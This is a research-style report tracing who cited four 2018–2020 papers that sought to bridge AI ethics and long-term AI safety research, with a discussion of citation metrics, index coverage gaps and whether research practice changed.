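# Who cited the 2018–2020 papers on bridging near-term and long-term AI concerns, and whether research practice changed

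## Background: two research communities and what citations can show about them

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on the harms that artificial intelligence can cause. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. AI safety covers how to keep AI systems, especially highly capable ones, from behaving in unintended and dangerous ways. In the late 2010s researchers often called AI ethics concerns "near-term" and AI safety concerns "long-term", and the two sides sometimes accused each other of diverting attention to the wrong problem. Between 2018 and 2020 four short papers, the "bridging papers", argued that the sides had more in common than their dispute suggested. Tracing what became of these papers requires citation and co-authorship records, which both have gaps that affect the two fields unevenly.

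### Two fields with different habits of publication

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves and could not control it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then set out a technical agenda in 2016, with five problems for machine-learning researchers: keeping a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, keeping it from dangerous experiments while it learns, preventing "reward hacking" (earning a high score by a route its designers never intended), supervising work too large for people to check, and keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from its training data. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good,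 also shaped the field heavily.

AI ethics drew on applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technical work gets done). Its researchers looked for bias in data and models, asked which institution should be held responsible when an automated decision harms someone, and tried to make such decisions understandable to the people they affect. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety and AI ethics differ in how they explain failures. If a lending model turned away applicants from poor districts, a safety researcher would tend to suspect that the developers had specified its objective badly. An ethics researcher would look at the lending history the model learned from and at whose interests the objective served.

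These descriptions were written in 2025 and are probably tidier than the fields looked from inside in 2018. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe similar origins but insist that the usual accounts of the two camps are stereotypes. The camps overlap, contain internal disagreements and leave many views out. The term "AI safety" has no settled definition either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a simple definition that includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Most fairness research would then count as safety research, but members of the safety community often speak and act in ways that conflict with so broad a definition.

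AI ethics has had its own conferences since 2018, when the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) both began. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers up to July 2025, which they could treat as a fair picture of the field. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they started from an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review).

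Much safety research is never written up as a paper. It appears instead in laboratory reports and on three web forums: LessWrong, the home of the "rationalist" community; the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot; and the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their causes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists such forums among the core sites where the community forms and produces knowledge, alongside forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

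Speed is one reason for the habit. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The article also includes a list, posted on LessWrong in 2023 by the AI professor David Krueger, of reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine-learning venues: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. These accounts describe the mid-2020s, and the habit may have been less marked when the bridging papers came out. Time pressure was presumably weaker in 2018, when, according to the article, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were still fairly relaxed about basic research.

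### Labels for problems and labels for people

"Near-term" and "long-term" described both problems and the people who worked on them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) documented both uses in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, one of the bridging papers. For the first use, they quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who described near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. The stock examples were data privacy, algorithmic bias and self-driving car accidents for the near term, and superintelligence for the long term.

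For the division between people, they pointed to Seth Baum, who had divided researchers into "presentists" and "futurists", and to Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had written of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists". Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all wrote bridging papers, so the description of two camps came partly from the literature that tried to reconcile them.

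Some institutions fit the "near-term" and "long-term" labels better than others. Prunkl and Whittlestone described AI Now, a research institute in New York, as clearly focused on present systems and their immediate effects. They described Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI as focused on far-reaching effects, but from systems at every level of capability, and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Whittlestone worked, as covering a much wider range.

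The labels also carried a judgement. Bristow and his co-authors note that "near-term" can belittle people who care about discrimination by implying they are short-sighted, and that it is inaccurate because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters those who adopt it, and it is misleading if loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade. Citations between the two communities are also hard to count, because a researcher can belong to one by topic and to the other by employer or place of publication. The count will depend on which criterion the analyst uses.

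### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in a reference list together with the passage in the text that points to it. Counting citations as a measure of influence assumes that each citing author took something from the cited work and built it into their own. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) describe this assumption in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* and collect the evidence against it. Authors also cite to persuade, to signal allegiance to a school of thought, or out of courtesy and routine. The largest survey they discuss, by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their own citations. In 54% of cases, the cited work had little or no influence on them.

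Researchers who want more than a total therefore look at citation function, meaning whether the citing text mentions a work in passing, uses it to support a claim, builds on its ideas or disputes them. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies of citation function and authors' motives for citing. Several of these studies separated influential citations from incidental ones and found that only a small share were influential. In one sample of 465 pairs of citing and cited papers in computational linguistics, 14.6% of the citations showed the later authors using or extending the earlier work; another study in the same field found 10.3%. These shares are far below the 46% that remains in Teplitskiy's survey, probably because visible use is a stricter test than an author's memory of being influenced.

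At the stricter rates, if 100 papers cited a paper, 10 to 15 of them would build on it. This is at best a rough guide for the bridging papers, because computational linguists build on one another's work by reusing methods and tools, and an essay about research priorities has none to reuse.

Open disagreement is rarer still in most of these studies. Negative citations made up 4.1% of citations in one sample of computational linguistics conference papers and 2.83% of some 25,600 citations in the humanities and social sciences, although a third study found 12%. Tahamtan and Bornmann relay the explanation that criticizing someone in print can end a friendship or be politically risky. A lack of negative citations is therefore weak evidence that readers agreed.

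Who cites a paper can matter as much as how often it is cited. One study in the review, by Danell, followed three highly cited papers on complementary and alternative medicine. Two were cited mainly by researchers in that field, mostly without criticism. The third reached readers outside the field and drew negative citations at a much higher rate, 39% among outsiders and 32% even among specialists. A paper addressed to two fields that disagree could get a similarly mixed reception, which a total citation count would not show.

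Judging a citation's function requires reading the passage around it. A work that an author mentions repeatedly, or relies on in the methods section, tends to matter more than one that appears once in a list of background references. These judgements are still uncertain. When researchers compared authors' reasons for citing with the reasons independent readers inferred, the two agreed only to a limited degree. In interviews with computer scientists and sociologists, over half of the citations had more than one function.

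In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. Analysts can then calculate what share of the lines join authors in the same field, and whether that share is higher than chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation for their study of the two fields because writing together requires real engagement with a colleague's agenda, whereas citation data are noisy.

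The preference for joint papers as evidence is reasonable if the question is collaboration, but a joint paper does not show which author learned from the other, or whether an argument about common ground or a shared supervisor brought them together. Counting joint papers also misses researchers who read a paper from the other field and change their minds but keep working with the same colleagues.

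### What the indexes count

The main citation indexes collect citations differently. Crossref is a registry through which publishers assign permanent identifiers (DOIs) to their articles. When publishers register an article, they may also deposit its reference list, which Crossref matches to other registered works. If they deposit no list, Crossref does not count the citations in that article. Google Scholar crawls the web and includes anything that looks academic. It finds more citations this way, but its records are of poor quality and outsiders cannot easily extract and check them.

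Citation indexes differ greatly in how many citations they find. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) compared six of them in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. They pooled the roughly three million citations that the indexes reported for 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006. Google Scholar had found 88% of these citations, while COCI, which OpenCitations built from the reference lists publicly available in Crossref, had found 28%.

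COCI's figure understates Crossref's coverage because some large publishers, including Elsevier, deposited their reference lists there at the time but did not make them public. The gap may also have narrowed since 2020. The test used famous documents, so it cannot give an exact conversion rate for a six-page conference paper, but it explains how two careful counts of the same paper can differ by a factor of two or three.

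Citation indexes are most likely to miss citations in preprints and forum posts. Martín-Martín and colleagues note that some preprint servers deposit no references with Crossref. A LessWrong post ordinarily has no DOI or formal reference list and links to papers in its text, and an index of scholarly references will usually miss those links. A safety researcher who responds to a bridging paper at length on the Alignment Forum will therefore most likely add nothing to its citation count, while an ethics scholar can add a citation with one sentence in a FAccT paper.

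So the indexes probably undercount safety readers. It is hard to say by how much, because the undercount is inferred from how the indexes work, not measured. Network studies can have the same gap. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because these had not passed peer review and might later reappear in conference proceedings. Both reasons are sound, but excluding preprints removes more of the record in a field that relies on them.

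### Noticed, used, acted on

Three questions about the bridging papers are easy to confuse: whether researchers noticed them, whether researchers used their ideas, and whether anyone worked differently because of them.

Citation totals are imperfect evidence even of whether researchers noticed the papers. Authors sometimes copy a reference from another paper's list without reading the work, a habit Bornmann and Leibel discuss as "lazy author syndrome". A copied reference still shows that the title was in circulation. Forum links and reading lists can show some of the attention that citation indexes miss.

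To tell whether anyone used the ideas, we have to read the citing passages. An author who organised a new study around Prunkl and Whittlestone's separation of AI's capabilities from its impacts would be using their paper, while one who listed it among several works on "the divide" would only have noticed it. Some use may also go uncited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields merely coexist, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. Similar ideas on both sides could therefore have been borrowed or invented independently.

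A change in research practice is the hardest to establish. It might appear as joint papers between the fields, safety work at ethics venues, or a research agenda that takes on problems from both. Each of these can have other causes, such as a new funder or a shared employer. To credit a bridging paper, one would want the change to come after it and some evidence connecting the two, such as an agenda that builds on the paper's argument or a researcher's own account of having changed course. A rise in joint papers after 2020 would match what the bridging authors hoped for, but it would be equally unsurprising without their papers, because the spread of large language models gave both fields the same systems to study.

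## 2017–2020: What the bridging papers asked researchers to do

The four bridging papers came out between June 2017 and June 2020. The two earlier ones mainly asked the near-term and long-term communities to do some of their work together. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to describe their priorities in new terms, and Baum asked them to study a period between present AI and human-level AI that he thought both communities had overlooked.

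### Appeals for shared work

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) urged AI experts on both sides, whom he called "presentists" and "futurists", to spend less energy debating each other. The paper appeared in *AI & Society*, online in June 2017 and in print in November 2018. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilization. He first made his case to general readers in an October 2016 column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Baum, 2016).

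Baum proposed dividing the field by motive instead of by time horizon. "Intellectualists" want to develop AI for its intellectual merit, and "societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society. Futurists and presentists were both split along these lines. Some futurists wanted to build human-level AI as a great scientific achievement, while others worried about its effects on future generations. Many presentists just wanted to build systems that worked, while others cared about discrimination or military robots. A fairness researcher and a superintelligence researcher would both be societalists, even if they disagreed about which effects mattered most.

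Baum suggested three things that societalists could do together. They could press for a norm that AI researchers should care about the social effects of their work. They could do technical research that applies to both weak and powerful systems. One example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, had said in an interview that the work was relevant to both. In his column, Baum had illustrated the overlap with two cases: a drone built to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to work on the stock market should not attack people. They could also work on policy, where Baum wanted more AI experts in government posts and rules general enough to outlast changes in the technology.

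Baum advised starting with near-term issues because AI researchers and policymakers already took them seriously. Norms formed around bias or self-driving cars might last until the AI then considered long-term had become near-term. Some people who began with near-term issues might also come to reflect on the ethics of future generations, and Baum wrote that many futurists had become futurists this way. He said this would benefit both sides and that he was advocating neither. An ethics researcher could still have read it as a plan to recruit people to long-term concerns, since he described no comparable movement from long-term to near-term concerns.

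Krakovna (2018) made a similar case in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an essay published in January 2018 on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale technological risks. She argued that immediate and longer-term safety work drew on different donors and people, so neither took much from the other, and she called those who care about the safety of current and future systems "natural allies".

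Stephen Cave, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had only two pages for their version. According to CSER, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, then a new journal, invited them to contribute. Publishing there in January 2019 brought their piece to AI researchers who might not have belonged to either camp.

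*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) asked each community to learn from the other. "Long-termists" should pay attention to present issues, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could affect long-term outcomes. "Short-termists" could benefit from the long-termists' forecasting and contingency work. For example, an ethics group might use a forecast about automation to decide which workplace systems to examine next.

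This request was more modest than Baum's. Each community could keep its priorities and read the other's work for what it needed, without accepting a new name or a common programme.

### New terms and a neglected period

Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre published their six-page paper at AIES in February 2020. It was the only one of the four to appear at a main AI ethics conference. They addressed both camps as a single "AI ethics and society" community, which covered everyone trying to make AI safe and beneficial.

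Prunkl and Whittlestone thought part of the quarrel came from muddled terms. Brundage, for example, defined the near term by date and the long term by the state of the technology. They proposed that researchers describe their work on four dimensions instead. "Capabilities" separates work on current systems from work on much more advanced ones, and "impacts" separates work on immediate effects on society from work on effects much further ahead. "Certainty" separates well-understood issues from speculative ones. "Extremity" separates work on effects of every size from work that gives priority to very large ones. Each dimension is a scale, so a project can fall between the two ends.

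The most important distinction is between capabilities and impacts. Suppose an employer uses a present-day algorithm that unfairly rejects applicants from one group. The algorithm's capabilities are near-term, but its effects on inequality could last for generations. Research on those lasting effects would not have clearly fit either of the old labels, "near-term" or "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone thought such questions might be neglected as a result, and they placed most of their own research in this area.

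Prunkl and Whittlestone used the certainty and extremity of AI's impacts to explain why people choose different problems. Researchers who want to prevent the worst outcomes may have to accept speculation, while those who want firm evidence tend to study harms already present. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension was perhaps a central cause of the divide.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that describing the field as two camps led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity by citing a survey of experts to show that it was not coming soon, but Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. They thought the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

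Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say exactly what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand the assumptions of people with different priorities. They suggested that conferences, workshops and journals could help by hosting debates on the underlying disagreements. They hoped for more collaboration and less hostility, more coherent research agendas, and attention to areas overlooked because of the two labels.

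Baum (2020) returned to the subject in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, published in the June 2020 issue of *Information*. This time he looked for common ground in a period rather than an activity. He defined near-term AI as systems that already exist or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as anything in between. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" was that some intermediate period matters from both presentist and futurist perspectives.

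Autonomous weapons could give both presentists and futurists a reason to study medium-term AI. Baum wrote that near-term AI could not adequately tell combatants from civilians but that medium-term AI might, so presentists who worry about these weapons have reason to look ahead. The weapons could also feed an arms race that shapes long-term AI, which would concern futurists. But the medium term could also be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists.

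Baum found mixed support for the hypothesis. The case was strongest for governance institutions, because they can last for decades. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI, whose documents covered issues such as privacy and the future of work. If the panel lasted like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, it might one day also deal with human-level AI. Baum also found some support in the case of militaries and national security agencies. He was less sure about cooperation between AI projects, and about companies, where much depended on whether research towards human-level AI would make money along the way.

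All of this concerned what presentists and futurists ought to care about, given their stated values. Baum acknowledged that their actual views mattered more for bridging the divide, but he left those to future research and the technical side of medium-term AI to computer scientists. He was therefore mostly asking other researchers to do studies he had not done.

Interest in an intermediate period continued at Cambridge. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, far enough to act before the effects of AI become entrenched. The University of Cambridge text is undated and has no named author, but it cites work from 2020. Because Whittlestone worked at the same university, it is weak evidence that the idea had spread.

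### What researchers would have done differently

The papers give no way to tell whether researchers had followed their advice, though most of the requests imply something an outsider could look for.

| Paper | Request | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | Regroup around concern for society, and cooperate on norms, technical research and policy | Later authors use "societalist" and "intellectualist"; people from both fields write joint papers or policy proposals |
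| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Long-term researchers attend to present issues; near-term researchers use forecasting and contingency work | Safety papers build on ethics research; ethics papers use forecasts or scenarios; the fields share projects |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Describe work by capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity, and state assumptions | Research agendas use the four dimensions; "near-term" and "long-term" become rarer or come with definitions; conferences host debates on priorities |
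| Baum (2020) | Study medium-term AI as possible common ground | Researchers publish medium-term studies, ask both communities what they think of them, and write shared agendas |

Baum's invented words are the easiest trace of his influence to interpret, because hardly anyone would write "societalist" in his sense without having come across his proposal. If the word is missing from later work, his regrouping did not catch on as a way of describing the field, though readers might still have agreed with him that the two sides should cooperate.

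Use of the four dimensions is harder to recognise because their names are ordinary words. Baum's 2020 paper, for example, lists six dimensions along which people define near-term and long-term AI: calendar time, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency. Three of them closely match Prunkl and Whittlestone's, and his discussion of impacts also covers their fourth, extremity. Baum submitted his paper eight days after the AIES conference ended. He cited theirs as an earlier attempt to bridge the divide but did not credit them with any part of the list. GCRI's summary described his paper as building on similar work by other researchers, including Prunkl and Whittlestone. Baum may have borrowed from them or arrived at the same distinctions independently. A later author's use of the dimensions is therefore good evidence of influence only if the passage refers to Prunkl and Whittlestone's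 paper.

A decline in the use of these labels would also be ambiguous. People might stop using "long-term" because AI advanced faster than they expected, whether or not they had read a paper on terminology. Some citations could even work against the request, since an author who cites a bridging paper only to show that there are two camps repeats the division that Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to stop relying on.

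The bridging papers refer to collaboration in general, so joint papers are an even less direct measure of what they asked for. Two researchers can run a workshop or advise a government together without publishing anything. Following Prunkl and Whittlestone's third recommendation, to understand other people's assumptions, might leave no record.

### Where the authors worked and whom they cited

The papers came mainly from people at institutes concerned with long-term or extreme risks, and none of the five authors worked at an institute devoted to the present harms of AI. Baum worked at GCRI, ÓhÉigeartaigh at CSER and Prunkl at the Future of Humanity Institute. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that people typically regarded the Future of Humanity Institute as having a long-term focus. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI also lists their paper on its website.

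The Leverhulme Centre, where Cave and Whittlestone worked, is a partial exception. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced it as a stand-alone centre with a £10 million grant to study both short-term and long-term challenges. But CSER had helped develop the proposal, and the announcement opened with the prospect of human-level AI. The centre's work was broader than that opening implied. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* described ten projects, on subjects including aligning AI with human values, making machine learning fair and interpretable, and AI and democracy. Cave and Whittlestone thus had colleagues in both fields. The two Cambridge centres also set up a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, whose stated aim is to shape the long-term impacts of AI.

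The long-term side probably had more to gain from a reconciliation. Baum described most AI researchers and policymakers as preferring near-term issues, and he reported that some researchers feared losing respectability if they worked on advanced future AI. An alliance with people who studied bias or road safety offered the long-term side a larger audience, which the near-term side already had.

The reference lists also include little work from AI ethics. Baum's 2018 paper lists 38 works, and the two on algorithmic bias are journalism: ProPublica's investigation of software that courts used to assess defendants, and a *New York Times* opinion piece by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. Baum used Crawford's article as his main example of the dispute because she had called fears of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by existing systems. In his conclusion, he rewrote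 her passage to say that the distraction was the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph. His list does include academic work on military robots and the law of robotics. He could not have cited a FAccT paper because the conference did not yet exist when he wrote his.

Prunkl and Whittlestone went further, with about a dozen of their 34 references dealing with the ethics or social effects of existing technology, including research on biased police data and a report by AI Now. But they mentioned most of these only in passing. They cited the works on privacy and bias to illustrate what "near-term" means, the AI Now report to help place that institute on their map of the field, and two pieces that Crawford wrote or co-wrote as examples of hostility to long-term concerns. They cited no FAccT papers, although the conference had met twice by the end of 2019. A six-page limit may explain some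 of this.

Three of the 56 references in Baum's 2020 paper are AIES papers, each with at least one author from the Leverhulme Centre. He again cited no FAccT papers and nothing devoted to algorithmic bias, even though social justice was his first example of what presentists care about.

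## 2019–2026: How often the papers were cited, and by whom

Citation counts are available only for Baum's two papers, and they are modest. Crossref listed 28 citations for his 2018 paper in April 2026, and another index listed 8 for his 2020 paper in 2024. Nine identified works cite at least one of the four bridging papers. Three of these are bridging papers themselves, and none is technical safety research. Most of the other citing works are unidentified, so the nine are too few and too unevenly gathered to estimate percentages for all citing works.

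### Counts for Baum's two papers

*List of Publications by Year* (2024), from the citation-tracking website Exaly, covers 58 of Baum's papers, on subjects from asteroid deflection to the ethics of AI. As of 1 February 2024, their median citation count was 17. The 2018 bridging paper had 24 citations and the 2020 paper had 8, though the latter had been out for less than four years.

Exaly's count of 24 citations for the 2018 paper and Crossref's count of 28, taken 26 months later, cannot be compared directly because the two indexes draw on different sources. Exaly may have counted works that Crossref lacks, or missed works that Crossref had, and Crossref's own figure for February 2024 could have been almost anything up to 28. If the counts were comparable, the paper would have gained four citations in those 26 months, after averaging between three and four a year since it went online in June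 2017. That would suggest that interest in it halved just as AI became a major public issue. Only two dated counts from the same index would show whether citations slowed.

Exaly's list does allow a comparison with other papers that Baum published in the same two journals.

| Paper by Baum | Journal | Year | Citations (Exaly, February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | *AI & Society* | 2017 | 66 |
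| **The 2018 bridging paper** | *AI & Society* | 2018 | 24 |
| *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* | *AI & Society* | 2020 | 57 |
| *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* | *Information* | 2018 | 11 |
| *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* | *Information* | 2018 | 10 |
| **The 2020 bridging paper** | *Information* | 2020 | 8 |
| *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | *Information* | 2021 | 24 |

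The table leaves out a two-page *AI & Society* piece from 2023, which had no citations yet. *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is the nearest match for the 2018 bridging paper, with the same author, journal and broad subject, and it came out in the year the bridging paper went online. It received almost three times as many citations. Of the papers in *Information*, the one on corporate governance had three times as many citations as the 2020 bridging paper, despite appearing a year later. Readers who cited Baum's work on AI evidently chose his other papers more often than his proposals for ending the dispute.

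Comparisons with other authors' papers are rougher. Exaly lists an impact factor of 3.1 for *AI & Society* and 1.7 for *Information*. An impact factor is normally the average number of citations in one year to articles from the previous two years. By February 2024, the 2018 paper, in *AI & Society*, had averaged about 3.6 citations a year, and the 2020 paper, in *Information*, about 2.2. Both averages are slightly above their journal's impact factor, but citation rates change as articles age, and differences this small could easily come from how the two figures are calculated. It is safest to conclude that both papers were cited about as often as an ordinary article in their journals.

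Google Scholar would probably give higher totals, but that would not necessarily mean the papers had more influence. Crossref lists 28 works that cite Baum's 2018 paper. At the 10 to 15% rate of use found in the computational linguistics studies, three or four of them would build on it, and one of those might well be Baum's own 2020 paper.

The other two bridging papers have no comparable figure. The publisher's page for *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, lists some citing works but gives no total, and Exaly's list covers only Baum's paper. A count from the same index as Baum's would be most useful for Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, because it could suggest whether publication at AIES brought it more readers.

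### Citations that the records miss

The publisher's list of articles citing Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is incomplete. It contains five articles, all published in 2023 or 2024 in journals belonging to Springer Nature, which also publishes *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that nobody cited the paper in its first four years and that no author at FAccT or AIES ever did.

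The list omits at least two earlier citations of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's piece. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited it at AIES in February 2020, and Baum cited it in *Information* a few months later. Neither paper came from Springer Nature. The absence of FAccT papers from the list is therefore no evidence that FAccT authors ignored the piece, and the dates don't show that interest began with the public argument over AI risk in 2023.

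Baum's 2018 paper could also lose citations because the free copy on GCRI's website, dated 2 April 2019, has the wrong DOI. That DOI ends in 0760-1, while the registered one, shown on the publisher's page, ends in 0734-3. GCRI (2020) gives the registered DOI on its web page about the paper.

If an author copies the reference from the free version, the author's publisher deposits it with Crossref, including the wrong DOI. Crossref may then credit the citation to whichever article has that DOI, or to none. The risk is greater because the journal charges for access, so readers without a subscription had good reason to use the free copy. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote before the date on that copy, gave the correct DOI.

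The number of citations missed this way is unknown. It may be very small, because many authors take references from a publisher's page or from reference software. But the total is only 28, so even three missing citations would matter.

Errors and omissions in reference lists add to the uncertainty in citation counts. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* lists Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's piece under "Nat. Mach. Learn." instead of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The entry has a Crossref link, so the mistake probably did no harm. The entry for Prunkl and Whittlestone has no such link, and an index that relies on DOIs could miss that citation. Missed citations would affect Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper more than the others, because conference papers often circulate as preprints and authors may cite either version.

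### Nine works that cite the papers

No published study seems to have sorted the bridging papers' citations by kind. The closest research deals with whole conferences. In an abstract in AIES's *Poster session 4*, Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang compared AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES with traditional computer science conferences by author demographics, content and citation patterns. They found that the ethics conferences had become clearly distinct and that their impact on other computer science conferences had grown. Technical researchers may therefore have become more likely to come across an AIES paper, but we can't tell from this whether they read Prunkl and Whittlestone.

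A small set of nine citing works can still be sorted. Three come from the bridging papers' own reference lists and five from the Springer Nature list. The ninth is *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, a collection of research summaries and commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI).

| Citing work | Bridging papers it cites | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) | Baum (2018) | Comment in an AI journal, partly from an existential-risk institute |
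| Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) | Baum (2018); Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | AI ethics conference paper (AIES) |
| Baum (2020) | All three earlier papers | Analysis from a catastrophic-risk institute |
| MAIEI (June 2020) | Prunkl and Whittlestone | Report by an AI ethics organisation |
| *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Ethics journal (*AI and Ethics*) |
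| *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (2024) | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Ethics journal (*AI and Ethics*) |
| *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (2023) | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Responsible AI, in a general science journal |
| *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (2024) | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Study of public attitudes, in *AI & Society* |
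| *Facilitators and Barriers of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Business* (2023) | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Information systems and business |

Three of the nine appeared in ethics venues, one at AIES and two in *AI and Ethics*. Counting by subject instead of venue would add MAIEI's report and the article on responsible AI, for a total of five. Two come wholly or partly from institutes that study existential or catastrophic risk. Two belong to other fields.

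The ethics works may lead because of how the list was compiled. Springer Nature publishes *AI and Ethics*, so citations from that journal appear on its page, but it does not publish the proceedings of FAccT, AIES or the leading machine-learning conferences. A list from the ACM, which publishes FAccT's proceedings, would probably have a different balance.

None of the nine comes from a governance or policy journal either, although governance scholars were writing on the same subject. For example, *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, examines the "alleged gulf" between near-term and long-term concerns and its consequences for AI policy.

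Sorting citing works by field shows little about Baum's 2018 paper, because only three of the 28 works Crossref counts have been identified. The rest, around nine in ten, could come from any field. The absence of technical safety work among the identified works is no more conclusive. Safety researchers may have ignored all four papers, or they may have cited them in preprints and forum posts that the publisher's list would not include.

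### How the bridging authors used each other's work

Each of the four bridging papers cites all the earlier ones, for a total of six citations. Baum's 2018 paper received three of these, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's received two, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's received one. If Crossref recorded all three of Baum's, they make up 11% of that paper's 28 citations.

Only one of the six is strictly a self-citation, Baum's 2020 reference to his 2018 paper. His total probably includes more, since Exaly lists eleven other works on AI that he wrote or co-wrote between 2020 and 2023, any of which could cite the 2018 paper. The 11% therefore covers only the known citations from within the group.

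Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also had an opportunity to cite themselves in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. At the end of 2019, the journal invited people who had written comment and perspective articles for it, roughly in the first half of that year, to reflect on how their subjects had developed. Both men contributed to the resulting article, *AI reflections in 2019* (Rich, Rudin and colleagues, 2020), which has 23 authors. A reference there to their own piece would raise its citation count without showing that anyone new had read it.

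The six citations serve different purposes. Baum's paper is the first of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's 13 references, which seem to follow the order of the text, so they probably cited him when they introduced the two camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited both earlier papers as evidence that people saw the field as divided in two. But they then argued that "near-term" and "long-term" described the real disagreements badly, so they were also mildly criticizing how the earlier authors had framed the problem.

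Baum made the most varied use of the earlier papers. In 2020 he took the names "presentist" and "futurist" from his own 2018 paper. He also grouped all three earlier papers as attempts to bridge the divide, and described their common theme as the practical point that near-term and long-term AI often call for the same steps. That description summarizes his own paper well, but Prunkl and Whittlestone's less well.

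Baum also used an example from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh when deciding how to define long-term AI. They had listed widespread job losses as a long-term issue separate from superintelligence. This suggested to Baum that the long term might include narrow systems with very large effects, as well as systems with human-level general intelligence. He acknowledged the case for a broader definition but kept to human-level AI. Of the six citations, this is the clearest instance of one author working through another's idea.

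Baum's proposed regrouping into "societalists" and "intellectualists" also fared disappointingly in his 2020 paper, where he again built his argument around presentists and futurists. That choice made sense for a paper about what the two camps had in common, but if Baum did not organise his next paper on the subject around his new terms, other researchers had little reason to do so.

Nine of the 56 references in Baum's 2020 paper are to works that a bridging author wrote or co-wrote, including four of Baum's own. According to the acknowledgements, those who commented on the paper included Ted Parson and Richard Re, who had co-written one of the few earlier studies of medium-term AI, and Matthijs Maas, who later wrote *Bridging the Gap* with Stix.

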